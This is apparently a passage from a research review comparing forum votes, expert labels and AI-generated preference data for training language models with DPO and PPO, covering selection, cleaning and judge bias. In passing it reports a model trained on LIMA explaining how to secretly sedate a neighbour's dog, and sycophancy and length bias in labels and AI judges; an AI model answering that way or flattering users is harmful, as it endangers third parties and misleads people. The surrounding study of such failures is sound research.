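The model was Tülu 2 13B, which had been through SFT but no preference training. Two of the 14 data sets contained forum votes, six contained human labels and six were AI-generated. The table shows some of the results after DPO, with scores out of 100 in six categories.

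| Training data | Pairs | Average | Truthfulness | Coding | Safety | Following instructions | Reasoning | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 47.8 | 55.4 |
| SHP-2 (forum votes) | 500,000 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 40.3 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 47.7 | 55.4 |
| Stack Exchange (forum votes) | 500,000 | 57.8 | 67.4 | 39.6 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 46.8 | 55.7 |
| HelpSteer (trained annotators) | 9,270 | 58.0 | 60.3 | 46.5 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 48.2 | 55.2 |
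| Chatbot Arena 2024 (users' choices) | 34,269 | 51.5 | 56.7 | 37.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 50.4 | 55.7 |
| UltraFeedback (AI ratings) | 60,908 | 61.0 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 50.9 | 55.3 |

SHP-2 combines votes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, so none of the rows shows the effect of Reddit alone.

Training on Stack Exchange data raised the average score by 1.0 point, entirely because truthfulness improved. The average of the other five categories fell by 1.0 point with both Stack Exchange and SHP-2, but rose by 0.7 points with HelpSteer and 2.5 points with UltraFeedback.

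The truthfulness score comes from one test, TruthfulQA, whose questions are meant to elicit common misconceptions. Factuality, which the researchers measured with exam-style questions, stayed between 54.7 and 55.7 for all 14 sets. Stack Exchange therefore probably taught the model to avoid these misconceptions, or to phrase its answers in a way that scores well on the test, without teaching it new facts.

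The drop in coding from 45.1 to 39.6 is surprising for a network known for its programming questions. It may be partly due to the tests, which count a problem as solved if any of ten attempts works. If DPO makes the attempts more alike, the score can fall even when a typical attempt is as good as before. Forum text can't be the whole explanation, because Chatbot Arena's pairs contain only AI-written answers and lowered the coding score even more.

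Chatbot Arena's data also cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues think this is because the site's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. The drop could also reflect users' dislike of refusals, since the safety tests partly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. The two forum sets had no comparable effect.

### How much one pair was worth

The average rose by 1.3 points per 10,000 pairs for HelpSteer, 0.7 for UltraFeedback and 0.02 for Stack Exchange. By this measure, one HelpSteer pair raised the average about as much as 65 Stack Exchange pairs. Wrong votes alone are unlikely to explain such a large ratio. According to the formula for label noise, nearly 44% of the votes would have to be wrong if the errors were random.

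The ratio also depends on the size of the sets, because the first pairs often improve a model more than later ones. Training on subsets of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs raised the average to between 57.3 and 58.1, about the same as training on HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs. Some of UltraFeedback's lead over HelpSteer therefore comes from having more pairs.

With Stack Exchange, by contrast, the first 61,000 pairs did not improve the average score, and the other 439,000 raised it by about a point. The TruthfulQA score was only 56.2 with the smaller set, so the large gain on that benchmark needed several hundred thousand pairs. At the same size, UltraFeedback reached 61.0 and HH-RLHF, a set of crowd workers' choices, reached 57.8.

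### The same votes with reinforcement learning

PPO worked better than DPO on the Stack Exchange votes. With the same 60,908 pairs, it raised the average from 56.8 to 57.3. Most of its advantage was in coding, where PPO scored 46.4 and DPO scored 42.4. DPO scored higher on truthfulness, with 56.2 against 54.2 for PPO.

PPO probably scored better on coding because it trains the language model on the model's own answers, and so never trains it to make a forum user's text more probable. PPO also avoided a large coding loss on Nectar, a set of AI-generated pairs, where it scored 45.6 and DPO scored 39.0, so its advantage is not specific to forum data.

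PPO took about three days, plus ten hours to train the reward model, while DPO on a set of this size took nine hours. For a team with limited computing power, half a point on general benchmarks may not justify the extra training time.

Adding Stack Exchange votes and four other datasets to UltraFeedback, a better source, didn't help PPO. When Ivison and colleagues trained reward models on this mixture instead of UltraFeedback alone, the final average fell from 62.2 to 61.6 with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, and from 62.8 to 61.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. They suspect that noisy Stack Exchange pairs harmed the larger reward model because it has more capacity to fit them, but the other four datasets could also be responsible.

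### What differed besides the source

These comparisons don't show what physicians' judgement would add. HelpSteer's annotators had training and guidelines, but they weren't specialists in the subjects they were judging. The 11 benchmarks test general abilities, so an assistant could become much better at advising patients without improving on any of them. Tülu 2 was also built on Llama 2, an older model that has more to gain from the average forum answer than a current model does.

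The sets also differ in their questions and in who wrote the answers. Forum users wrote both answers in the forum pairs, whereas 17 language models wrote those in UltraFeedback. The strength of those models seems to have mattered little. Average scores were 57.3 with 10,000 pairs from the strongest models, 58.1 with the middle group and 57.5 with the weakest. Averages varied more with the source of the questions, from 56.7 to 58.9, although those subsets also differed in size.

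The training settings may have put the votes at a disadvantage. The researchers chose a $\beta$ of 0.01, a tenth of the usual minimum, after pilot runs on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, then used it for every dataset. A higher $\beta$ might have suited noisy votes better, although the experiments by Gao and colleagues give little reason to expect it.

UltraFeedback still leads when the instruction-following category is excluded, with a gain of 3.3 points compared with 1.2 for HelpSteer and 1.1 for Stack Exchange. It had an advantage in that category because GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback and also judged some of the category's tests.

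In one comparison, the researchers changed little except how they ranked UltraFeedback's answers. The average was 60.3 when they used GPT-4's overall score and 61.0 when they used the mean of its separate ratings for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a systematic study of newer DPO datasets, points out that UltraFeedback sometimes gives the preferred and the rejected answer the same score, so its overall ratings are rather coarse.

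The HelpSteer3 study provides a newer comparison, with a stronger model and better-qualified annotators. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.3-70B on several data sets and measured how often each model picked the better answer.

| Training data | Pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 9,125 | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| HelpSteer3, general questions | 18,638 | 77.1 | 69.7 |
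| HelpSteer3, science only | 4,918 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer3, all subsets | 40,476 | 78.5 | 68.9 |

The specialists' science pairs did about as well as nearly four times as many general pairs, which is mildly encouraging for expert data. But the full HelpSteer3 set was barely better than HelpSteer2, despite being much larger and including specialists' pairs. The pair counts include some ties, which the researchers left out of training.

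### From Reddit to news, and from engineering to cooking

A team may train a model on one kind of text and use it on another. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested this by training models on Reddit posts and having them summarise news articles. The 92,000 preference pairs contained summaries of Reddit posts, labelled with human preferences rather than votes. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred each model's summary to a human-written one. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each of several answers to the same question with their average.

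| Training on Reddit | Llama-3.1-8B: Reddit, news | OLMo-3-7B: Reddit, news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0, 16.0 | 41.8, 39.1 |
| SFT | 59.6, 36.1 | 43.1, 39.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9, 58.1 | 40.7, 41.7 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3, 59.7 | 48.2, 41.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6, 58.8 | 51.1, 42.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO raised Llama's win rate on news by 22 points over SFT, to almost the same level as PPO and GRPO. They emphasise that this was still 32 points lower than its win rate on Reddit, and conclude that DPO and similar methods generalise poorly. However, the gap is large because DPO did so well on Reddit. A team that tested its model only on forum questions would still have greatly overestimated its performance on news. With OLMo, DPO made little difference on either kind of text.

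The second half of the study did use forum votes. The researchers trained models on r/AskEngineers, where people ask engineers questions, and tested them on that forum and on r/AskCulinary, a cooking forum. They also made preference pairs from r/AskCulinary questions, with a new answer from Llama-3.3-70B as the preferred answer and the forum's answer as the rejected one. To calculate win rates, GPT-5-nano again compared the models' answers with the forum's preferred answers.

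| Training data | Llama: engineering, cooking | OLMo: engineering, cooking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6, 61.4 | 60.7, 57.3 |
| Engineering forum, SFT | 60.7, 60.1 | 61.3, 64.4 |
| Engineering forum, SFT then DPO on votes | 60.7, 61.5 | 60.3, 57.5 |
| Cooking forum, SFT | 63.8, 64.9 | 61.7, 66.7 |
| AI-written cooking answers, SFT | 72.8, 76.0 | 72.2, 66.7 |
| AI-written cooking answers, SFT then DPO | 72.8, 75.5 | 63.6, 65.3 |

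DPO on the votes barely improved Llama over SFT and lowered OLMo's cooking score by 7 points. Llama did much better with the pairs that had AI-written answers, but SFT alone had already reached 76.0, so the improvement didn't come from DPO.

The two SFT runs on cooking questions are the cleanest comparison of human-written and AI-written answers. Llama scored 11 points higher on cooking when trained on the AI-written answers, while OLMo scored the same with both. Llama may have benefited from training on answers written by a larger model from its own family. GPT-5-nano may also score AI-written text higher than forum text, and the researchers did no large human evaluation that could settle this.

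Human-written answers preserved more variety. In the summarisation experiment, Llama wrote 16 summaries of each article, and the researchers measured how much their meanings differed. The score was 0.30 after SFT on human-written news summaries but only 0.07 after SFT on AI-written ones. Low variety may be harmless or even useful for factual questions, but clients of a counselling assistant would probably notice if they all got nearly the same reply.

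### Forum data in medicine and crisis support

Li, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions A Case Study in Clinical Reasoning*, trained Llama models to ask patients follow-up questions. They trained one version only to imitate questions that users had asked on r/AskDocs. For the others, they had a language model rewrite forum questions to make them better or worse, then used DPO on the pairs. The questions in each pair differed either in one of six qualities, such as clarity or medical accuracy, or in overall quality.

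GPT-4o compared the trained models' questions with the untrained model's. In a separate test, the models questioned a simulated patient, and another part of the system used the replies to answer each of 302 medical questions.

| Training | Win rate: 3B, 8B | Correct answers (%): 3B, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0, 50.0 | 73.5, 72.5 |
| SFT on forum questions | 61.0, 58.2 | 79.0, 85.1 |
| DPO, better or worse overall | 65.9, 66.1 | 83.8, 85.8 |
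| DPO, six separate qualities | 65.0, 65.1 | 87.8, 88.1 |

Training on forum questions alone eliminated 46% of the 8-billion-parameter model's errors, and DPO on the six qualities eliminated 57%. Forum data did much better here than in the finance and history experiments, perhaps because asking a useful question requires fewer new facts than answering one. The training method changed along with the data, so this isn't a fair test of forum data against curated data.

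Li and colleagues checked GPT-4o by having it compare questions from verified medical experts with questions from other people, and it favoured the experts' questions. This suggests a cheap compromise for the medical team, which could select forum answers by verified professionals before looking at any votes.

In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) used votes and then human ratings to train Mistral-7B to write supportive replies to posts on r/SuicideWatch, a closely moderated Reddit forum for people in crisis. After SFT on popular comments, they ran DPO on 4,390 pairs, most of them labelled using votes. In some pairs, the preferred reply was a popular comment and the rejected one was the model's own. Members of the public then scored replies from the model, GPT-5-nano and the forum on five qualities, and the researchers used these scores to create another 675 pairs for a second round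 of DPO.

After the first round, raters scored the model far above the original Reddit comments, giving the model 4.36 out of 5 for empathy and the comments 2.93. But they did not score Mistral-7B before training, so it may already have written better replies than the forum's users.

The second round brought smaller changes. Different people rated the two versions, so the fairest measure is each version's distance from GPT-5-nano, whose replies both groups scored. The second round cut the model's deficit on practical advice from 0.35 points to 0.08. Empathy and connection changed little, and the deficit on safety grew from 0.05 to 0.10. The model's average reply grew from 239 words to 331, which could by itself make the advice seem more practical.

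Kim and colleagues conclude that community feedback works best combined with direct human evaluation. That may be right, but the experiment can't separate their effects, because the second round built on the first and its pairs included replies by GPT-5-nano. Nobody with clinical training judged the replies. On a separate counselling benchmark, the finished model offered unsolicited medical advice more often than the three larger models it was compared with.

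### How the choice of judge affects the ranking

In the experiment on follow-up questions, the ranking of the models depended on how they were evaluated. Models that learned from overall comparisons scored slightly better with GPT-4o as the judge, but those that learned the six qualities separately led to more correct answers. Medical experts compared the two 3-billion-parameter versions with the untrained model and gave both a win rate of 59.4%. The differences were small, and 4 points in accuracy amounts to 12 of the 302 questions.

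The HelpSteer3 study found a larger reversal. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on multilingual pairs and another on English pairs, and the multilingual one scored higher on RM-Bench, by 82.4 to 79.9. They then used each reward model to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. On Arena Hard, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, the assistant trained with the English reward model scored higher, by 87.0 to 69.8. The English reward model was much more biased towards long answers. RM-Bench penalises this bias, whereas AI judges often share it.

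AI judges can also miss a difference that a specialist would notice. On r/AskCulinary, someone asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. The model trained on engineers' answers wrote about fat, smoke and the risk of fire. Karouzos and colleagues found that AI judges often rated such replies as helpful, though a cook might have wanted an answer about flavour and gravy. The forum's preferred answer to this question was easy to beat, because it only recommended roasting potatoes under the bird.

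*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that AI judges' preferences differ substantially from people's when comparing long answers with citations. The judges sometimes respond to superficial features, such as an answer's length or the year of a cited source. The paper recommends letting the judges open the cited documents.

The most direct comparison of expert and lay judges uses MultiPref, in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. The experts had graduate degrees in relevant subjects, according to *ResponseRank*. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. If every such disagreement were a random error by the crowd workers, a team would need about 1.5 crowd-labelled pairs to replace each expert-labelled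 one. The true figure is probably higher, because unanimous pairs tend to be easier.

The disagreement may not all come from differences in expertise. On MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts gave opposite verdicts on 8.5% of comparable items. In MultiPref, the two experts who judged each pair disagreed about half the time.

Despite the reversals, experts and crowd workers ranked MultiPref's six language models in the same order. Jha warns against reading too much into this, because changing the group of judges typically shifted a model's win rate by about 2 points. Two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping places. With ten models instead of six, the chance that at least one would move is 86%. Many of the differences between data sources in this section are smaller than 4 points, so a different group of judges could well rank the sources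 differently.

Using an AI judge to settle such cases introduces bias. Three open models that Jha tested all agreed more often with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. They were also unreliable, reversing their verdicts on 24 to 45% of pairs when the two answers were swapped. If the medical team compares an assistant trained on physicians' pairs with one trained on votes, such a judge could bias the result slightly towards lay preferences.

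A researcher could use MultiPref to run DPO twice on the same questions and answers, once with the experts' choices and once with the crowd workers', and have both groups judge the resulting models. This would isolate the effect of the labels, but would not show how either model compares with one trained on forum answers and votes.

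## Whether fewer, better pairs beat more pairs

Some researchers have kept the source of the data fixed and tested whether part of a data set can train a better model than all of it.

In *LIMA*, the best-known argument for small sets, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 examples. On 300 test questions, crowd workers judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The workers also tended to prefer its answers to those of a same-sized model trained on 52,000 examples.

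LIMA took 750 of its 1,000 examples from community sites, so its results don't show that expert data is better than forum data. Stack Exchange supplied 400, the how-to site wikiHow 200 and a Reddit forum for creative writing 150. The researchers wrote another 200 answers themselves. They selected the Reddit stories by hand because, in their experience, witty comments on Reddit often get more votes than informative ones.

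In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues trained one copy of a smaller model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT rated the first model's answers half a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. The filter required at least 10 votes, but it also removed answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or written in the first person, so the difference can't be attributed to quality alone. Training on up to 16 times as many filtered answers brought no further improvement.

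A small set also leaves gaps. LIMA's training examples included only 13 about harmful requests. The model answered 80% of 30 sensitive test questions safely, but when asked how to secretly sedate a neighbour's barking dog, it named a drug and explained the dosing.

LIMA used SFT, where the model learns to copy any poor answer left in the data. In DPO, a poor answer can be useful as the rejected half of a pair, so selection methods designed for SFT can fail badly. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used one such method, which measures how much the question helps a model predict the answer, to choose the pairs of Reddit summaries whose preferred and rejected versions differed most on this measure. DPO on those pairs gave a win rate of 1.75%, compared with 46.5% for randomly chosen pairs.

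### How to score a pair

Selection for DPO usually means scoring every pair, sorting the pairs by score and keeping part of the list. The score can be the gap between the rewards that a reward model gives the two answers. It can also be the implicit reward gap, $\beta\,m(y_w)-\beta\,m(y_l)$, computed from a model that has already had some DPO training. This gap measures how strongly the model ranks the answer labelled as better above the other, and it is negative when the model ranks the rejected answer higher.

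Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 random pairs and used it to calculate implicit gaps for the whole set. These gaps often disagreed with those from a separate reward model, so the researchers combined the two. They converted each gap into a rough probability that the label is right, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and calculated

$$P = \frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 combine to 0.97. If the second is only 0.2, the result falls to 0.69, so a pair needs a high probability from both scores to rank near the top.

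A third approach estimates a pair's influence on a validation set, a separate group of pairs that represents what the model should learn. For a pair $d$ with loss $\ell(d)$, the usual approximation is

$$I(d) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(d).$$

If the product is positive, a small training step on the pair should also lower the validation loss. The product is slow to calculate. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that scoring 5,000 pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model took about ten hours. The paper also introduces a substitute that took five minutes. The substitute combines the implicit gap with the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a copy trained on the validation set.

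Each score depends on someone's earlier judgement. A reward model was trained on other preference pairs, and a validation set has its own labels. A team that uses these scores to choose which 10% of its pairs to keep is therefore using more information than those pairs contain.

### Large gaps, small gaps or the middle

Deng and colleagues found that the most useful pairs were those with a large gap between the preferred and rejected responses. The table shows win rates, judged by GPT-4, after DPO on 2,000 pairs selected in different ways. The summaries of Reddit posts were ranked by human annotators rather than by forum votes. The helpfulness and safety conversations come from Anthropic.

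| Pairs used | Reddit summaries | Anthropic's conversations | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |
| 2,000 at random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Largest reward-model gaps | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| Largest implicit gaps | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Most negative implicit gaps | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| Highest combined score | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |

Only the combined score did well on all three sets. On Anthropic's conversations, pairs selected with the reward model were slightly worse than pairs selected at random, even though the model was one of the best of its size on a standard benchmark. Deng and colleagues suspect that it was unfamiliar with the kind of preferences in that set. The same could happen if the medical team used a general reward model to filter forum pairs about drug doses.

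The gains were smaller on the more demanding AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter Llama base model trained on 6,000 selected UltraFeedback pairs, about a tenth of the set, scored 19.5 after correction for length, compared with 17.3 when trained on all the pairs and 12.3 when trained on a random tenth. Across seven combinations of model and data, the selected tenth beat the full set by between 0.2 and 8.0 points.

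Large gaps probably help because labels are more often right when one answer is clearly better. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train the same model on three groups of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and also found that performance fell as the gap between the two answers' ratings narrowed. They still used the close pairs. After running DPO on the clear pairs, they ran SFT on the preferred answers from the 7,387 closest ones, which worked better than DPO alone. DPO can make two similar answers both less likely, and SFT avoids this. With forum data, the SFT step would help only if the preferred answers were worth imitating.

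In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps, rather than the largest. They argue that a model learns little from pairs it already ranks confidently, because DPO gives those pairs a small gradient weight. The weight is 0.5 for a pair with a gap of 0, but only about 0.05 for a pair with a gap of 3.

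The argument has two weaknesses. Qi and colleagues calculate the gaps with a finished assistant, but each pair's weight depends on the model being trained and starts at 0.5. They also rank pairs by the signed gap, so they first select the pairs with the most negative gaps. The finished assistant contradicts the labels on these pairs most strongly, and many of those labels may be wrong.

Even so, the method worked. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which scored 2.57 before DPO in these tests.

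| Data set | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest-gap 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Reddit votes | 17.84 | 16.58 | 17.92 |
| Skywork preference pairs | 18.13 | 19.60 | 20.56 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.44 | 17.53 | 18.41 |
| RLHFlow preference pairs | 18.74 | 18.57 | 19.85 |

Zhang and colleagues found that neither the least nor the most influential pairs were best for training. They divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued training two small models on each group. Pairs with low influence made the models worse at ranking new pairs. Pairs with high influence helped at first, but then the test loss rose even as the average margin kept growing.

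This can happen because the loss falls very little when an already wide margin widens further. Suppose training raises one pair's margin from 1 to 5 but lowers another's from 0.5 to −1. The average margin rises from 0.75 to 2, but the average loss also rises, from 0.39 to 0.66, because the model now ranks the second pair in the wrong order. Only the group with medium influence steadily improved both measures. Zhang and colleagues used the scores that take less compute to select 50 to 64% of the pairs, which raised win rates by an average of 13.58 percentage points over training on all of them.

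These findings conflict less than they appear to. Deng and colleagues calculated gaps with a model trained on a sample of the same data, so a very negative gap indicated a pair that contradicted the rest of the set. Qi and colleagues used an assistant trained on other data, so a negative gap could mean that the label was wrong or that the pair showed a preference the assistant had yet to learn. This explanation fits the results, but neither study tested it.

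Researchers also disagree on whether a good selection for one model is good for another. Zhang and colleagues found that a pair could help one model and harm another. But Qi and colleagues got similar results whichever of three models calculated the gaps, and Deng and colleagues successfully reused their selection on larger models. A team can probably borrow a selection to save computing, but it should compare the trained model with one trained on a random subset of the same size. Without this comparison, it can't tell whether the selection helped or the full set was larger than necessary.

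### Reddit votes cut to a tenth

The Reddit result in the table above is the most relevant one for forum data. Training on about 38,500 selected pairs worked as well as training on all 385,000, but a random tenth of the pairs still produced 92% of the full set's improvement over the starting model. Most of the saving therefore came from redundancy in the votes. The selected pairs led the random ones by 1.34 points on an 805-question benchmark, and a lead of that size could partly be luck.

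Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on different shares of the Reddit votes, always starting with the smallest gaps. The table gives the models' accuracy on RewardBench.

| Share of Reddit pairs | Approximate number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19,000 | 62.8 |
| 10% | 39,000 | 70.6 |
| 15% | 58,000 | 71.1 |
| 20% | 77,000 | 70.8 |
| 30% | 116,000 | 69.8 |
| 50% | 193,000 | 69.9 |
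| 100% | 386,000 | 70.1 |

Training on all the pairs gave accuracy one point lower than training on 15% of them, while training on only 5% lowered it by more than eight points. The drop at 5% may come from having too few pairs, or from a high share of wrong labels among those with the most negative gaps. Either explanation is a reason not to cut a set as far as possible. The time saved was also modest. On the Skywork pairs, scoring, selecting and training took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for training on everything.

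### Removing doubtful pairs

A team can also remove only the pairs that look wrong, rather than keep just a small share. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four data sets. They trained Llama-3-8B with SFT and DPO on each cleaned set and used a separate reward model to score its answers. The table shows the average scores for some of the methods, where higher is better.

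| Cleaning method | Anthropic's conversations | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six reward models: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models: swap labels | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o: swap labels | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep 6,000 varied questions | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

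The only method that improved all four data sets was removing the pairs that most of the six reward models ranked in the opposite order. Of the 52 combinations of method and data set, only 22 scored higher than no cleaning. Several methods look better on the study's other measure, the share of answers that GPT-4o judged at least as good as those from the model trained on uncleaned data. But this measure counts ties as successes, so two equally good models can score above 50%.

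Yeh and Li found that removing a doubtful pair usually worked better than swapping its labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of conversations about safety, removal did better by more than 5 points with the same flagged pairs. Many of the 50 flagged pairs they examined from HelpSteer2 had vague questions, which had led to generic or invented answers. Swapping the labels of such a pair only makes the other bad answer the preferred one. Some of the flagged labels were also already correct.

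Cleaning also helped with noise-corrected DPO, so it is still useful when the loss corrects for noise. However, none of the four datasets contains forum votes. Six general reward models could also make the same mistake about a specialised subject, and their majority vote would then remove the correct pairs.

### Putting pairs back

*When Data is the Algorithm* describes the construction of UltraMix, a data set that can illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of strict filtering. The researchers started with five open data sets, of which TuluDPO was the best and largest. A language model rated the quality of each question, and a reward model scored both answers. In four of the sets, the reward model's scores matched the recorded label for only 70 to 80% of pairs.

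For their first selection, the researchers kept pairs with good questions and a preferred answer that scored higher than the rejected one, and dropped those with the lowest-scoring preferred answers. The resulting 170,000 pairs did slightly better than TuluDPO on average, but worse on coding and instruction following. The researchers then added 17,000 pairs about mathematics and code, and finally 3,000 pairs with requests for information or reasoning, including some with only average questions. The table shows the average scores of two models on 14 benchmarks.

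| Training data | Pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | About 270,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| First selection | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With more mathematics and code | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| Final UltraMix | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

UltraMix was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and gave better results on all eight models in the study. But for Llama, strict filtering added only 0.2 points, while putting 20,000 pairs back added 1.9. The strict filter had removed too many of the questions that teach a model to follow instructions. On two of the smaller models, the strictly filtered data gave worse results than TuluDPO.

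The final set includes pairs from the other four sources, so it is more than a cleaned version of TuluDPO. Its success is evidence for choosing pairs carefully and covering a wide range of tasks, rather than for keeping as few pairs as possible. The study also found that mathematics and coding scores depended more on the number of mathematics and coding pairs than on their share of the set. This qualifies LIMA's finding that more examples didn't help.

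HelpSteer was carefully annotated but raised Llama's average by only 0.35 points, compared with 3.87 for TuluDPO. The researchers found that many of HelpSteer's pairs contained two answers of similar quality, and rated about a third of its questions as average or worse.

### Curation over millions of pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* combined careful selection with far more data, collecting 40 million preference pairs and keeping 26 million to train reward models. It did not use them for DPO, so the results show how well models judge answers rather than how well they write them.

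People checked a small part of the data, and language models used those pairs as examples when labelling similar ones. The process then repeated, focusing on pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. About a million pairs went through this stage. The developers checked the rest automatically. They kept pairs where the trained reward models agreed with the original label and had language models examine many of the others.

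An experiment on an early version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, separated the effects of size and curation. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting set did not improve the reward model, whereas accuracy kept rising as the developers added curated pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1.8% of the dataset, or about 290,000 pairs, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

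The developers also tested different kinds of curation during the first round. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, whereas filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Stronger AI judges might narrow the difference today.

The benefit of human checking depended on how annotators worked. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their choices improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer to that question should contain. It reached 3.2 points when they also followed a detailed procedure and could use search engines, run code and consult language models. A physician who ranks answers quickly from memory may therefore provide much less useful labels than one who looks up the guideline.

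Reversing labels worked better here than in the cleaning benchmark. The developers returned some of the rejected pairs to the training set with their labels reversed, and the 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. They had stronger evidence for each reversal because their judges had learned from human-checked examples. A team without such evidence would do better to remove the pair.

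### Whether filtering can replace experts

If training on a filtered set works better than training on the full set, some of the full set's pairs were redundant or harmful, but this doesn't show that experts' pairs are better than forum users' pairs. The selection studies support the claim that filtering can help, though their results depend heavily on the method. None of them compares expert data with forum data, and the earlier study where 9,270 HelpSteer pairs matched 500,000 forum pairs didn't involve specialists.

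Experiments by Qi and colleagues give a rough idea of how much filtering can improve forum-vote data. Reward models trained on all the Reddit pairs were 70.1% accurate, compared with 73.9% for all of UltraFeedback. Training on a selected tenth of the Reddit pairs raised accuracy to 70.6%, which closed about an eighth of the gap. On AlpacaEval, the selection closed a similar share of a much smaller gap. UltraFeedback was rated by AI, so the gap between forum data and good expert data could be larger or smaller.

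Filtering can remove jokes, vague questions and many wrong labels, but it can't add a correct answer that no forum user wrote. Filtering with general models also tends to keep what those models score highly, even where a specialist would disagree.

Instead of ranking every pair, the medical team's physicians could rank a small validation set, and the team could keep the forum pairs whose influence supports the physicians' choices. A small set may be enough. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), influence scores detected labels biased towards long answers about as well with 50 validation examples as with larger sets. For sycophancy, the improvement levelled off at about 100 examples. Language models were worse at detecting both biases, even when shown as many as 50 examples.

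A set of 100 comparisons would cost just under $400 at the rate the psychotherapists received for the counselling pairs. Length and sycophancy are relatively easy to detect because they affect many pairs in a similar way. But a wrong dose of an uncommon drug might appear in only a few forum answers and in none of the 100 comparisons, so physicians would still have to check the pairs where a mistake could do serious harm.
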